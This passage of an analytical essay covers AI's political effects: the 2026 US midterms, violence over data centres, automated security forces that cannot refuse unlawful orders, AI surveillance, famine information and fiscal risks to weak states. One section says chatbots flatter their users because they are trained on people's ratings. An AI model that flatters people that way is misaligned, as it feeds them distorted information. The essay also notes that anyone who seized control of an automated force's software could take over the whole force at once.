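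Observers disagree about how much AI affected the congressional results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as other causes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That is compatible with Hashim's view, because a voter can have several major reasons and would often have voted the same way without one of them.

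The results are some evidence against the fear that AI companies can simply buy elections. Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign group, lost the only one of that night's competitive races that it entered. But by Gage's count, campaign groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, while those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The industry could also afford to spend far more in future.

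A party can also win an election and still fail to pass a law. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump could veto it, as Revell (2026) also notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If Democrats held the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. Newton warns that Congress spent years debating social media after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation.

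Voters were still able to punish the AI industry in 2026. But firms and governments still depended on those voters' work, so the elections could not show what would happen once that dependence ended.

### Threats and gunfire

Some disputes over AI have turned violent. American officials have faced death threats and gunfire over data centre projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, which also reports that more than 500 towns have restricted building and that councils have closed public comment. Police have arrested residents at public meetings (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

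These incidents are serious, but far less organised or widespread than the violence in Punjab or Iraq. Most of the opposition has been lawful, and much of it has succeeded. Closing public comment is risky because it removes a peaceful way to object. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If so, the chance to win a local vote may help prevent violence.

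### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers and police sometimes save lives by refusing to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire. But such restraint cannot be relied on. Four months earlier, Chinese soldiers had shot large numbers of civilians in Beijing.

AI could make government restraint rarer. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot treat its security forces, or the people it recruits them from, too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would weaken that limit. Barak gives a civilian example, in which AI systems doing tax officials' work would not leak information or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents.

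A simple calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose an unlawful order will succeed only if 20 commanders obey it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

0.9²⁰ = about 12%

If one commander controls an automated force that can do the same job, the chance is 90%. Real commanders influence one another, so the difference would usually be smaller, but removing anyone from the chain still leaves one fewer person who could stop the order.

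Automating the armed forces would probably make a mutiny like the Congo's in 1960 less likely, because machines do not need pay or promotion. But it would probably make repression easier, as well as coups by a few people at the top. Anyone who gained control of the software could take over the whole force at once, and a single flaw could disable every unit. A government that replaced soldiers with machines could also create a large group of trained and angry men, as the occupiers of Iraq did when they disbanded its army in 2003.

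Governments already use AI surveillance against unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases helped suppress it. China has exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

### Better information or better flattery

AI could correct some of the ignorance that made China's famine so deadly. A system that estimated harvests from satellite images would not depend on reports from local officials. Even an estimate that was off by 10% would have shown that the figures Mao received for 1958 were false, because they were about twice the true harvest.

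Barak argues that AI could monitor governments very well. Officials could not hide wrongdoing from it among huge numbers of documents, and overseers could let it read secret files and then erase its memory. This would protect the public only if oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens had powerful AI of their own.

A ruler's own AI could become a source of flattery. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Officials who feared a ruler could choose or adjust a system to give pleasing results, or supply it with false data. People who knew they were being watched would also hide their complaints. AI is therefore more likely to improve a ruler's knowledge of crops and roads than of the opinions of frightened people.

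Accurate information would still not help people whose ruler was willing to let them die. Stalin's government knew that Ukrainians were starving in 1933 and closed the republic's borders to stop them from leaving.

### Rich democracies and weak states

In late 2026, rich democracies had few of the conditions for civil war. Their governments could pay soldiers and collect taxes, and parties competed for power mainly through elections. An AI-driven shift is more likely to weaken elections and civil rights there than to start a war. That could still be dangerous, since early research suggests moves away from democracy are more likely to turn violent during an economic downturn. Mass unemployment might have a similar effect even if output was growing, but nobody has been able to test this.

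Civil wars have been concentrated in poorer countries with weak governments, so the same percentage increase in risk would lead to many more wars there than elsewhere. AI could also cut these governments' revenue. Carvalho explains that an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries in other countries for using it, leaving little profit for those countries to tax. Sales tax revenue would fall too if many people lost their incomes.

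A government that could not pay its soldiers would risk a mutiny like the Congo's, and it could hardly afford to replace them with machines. Its opponents might find cheap weapons easier to get. Rebels in Myanmar, for example, have used modified commercial drones against the army since the 2021 coup.

AI may displace few workers directly for many years in weak states where most people farm or trade in street markets. The danger is greater in those that rely on selling office services abroad and already have armed groups competing for power. People there could vote out their own leaders, but not the foreign governments best placed to tax the AI companies. Bengal's voters had the same problem in 1943, when a cabinet in London controlled the ships that could have brought them food.
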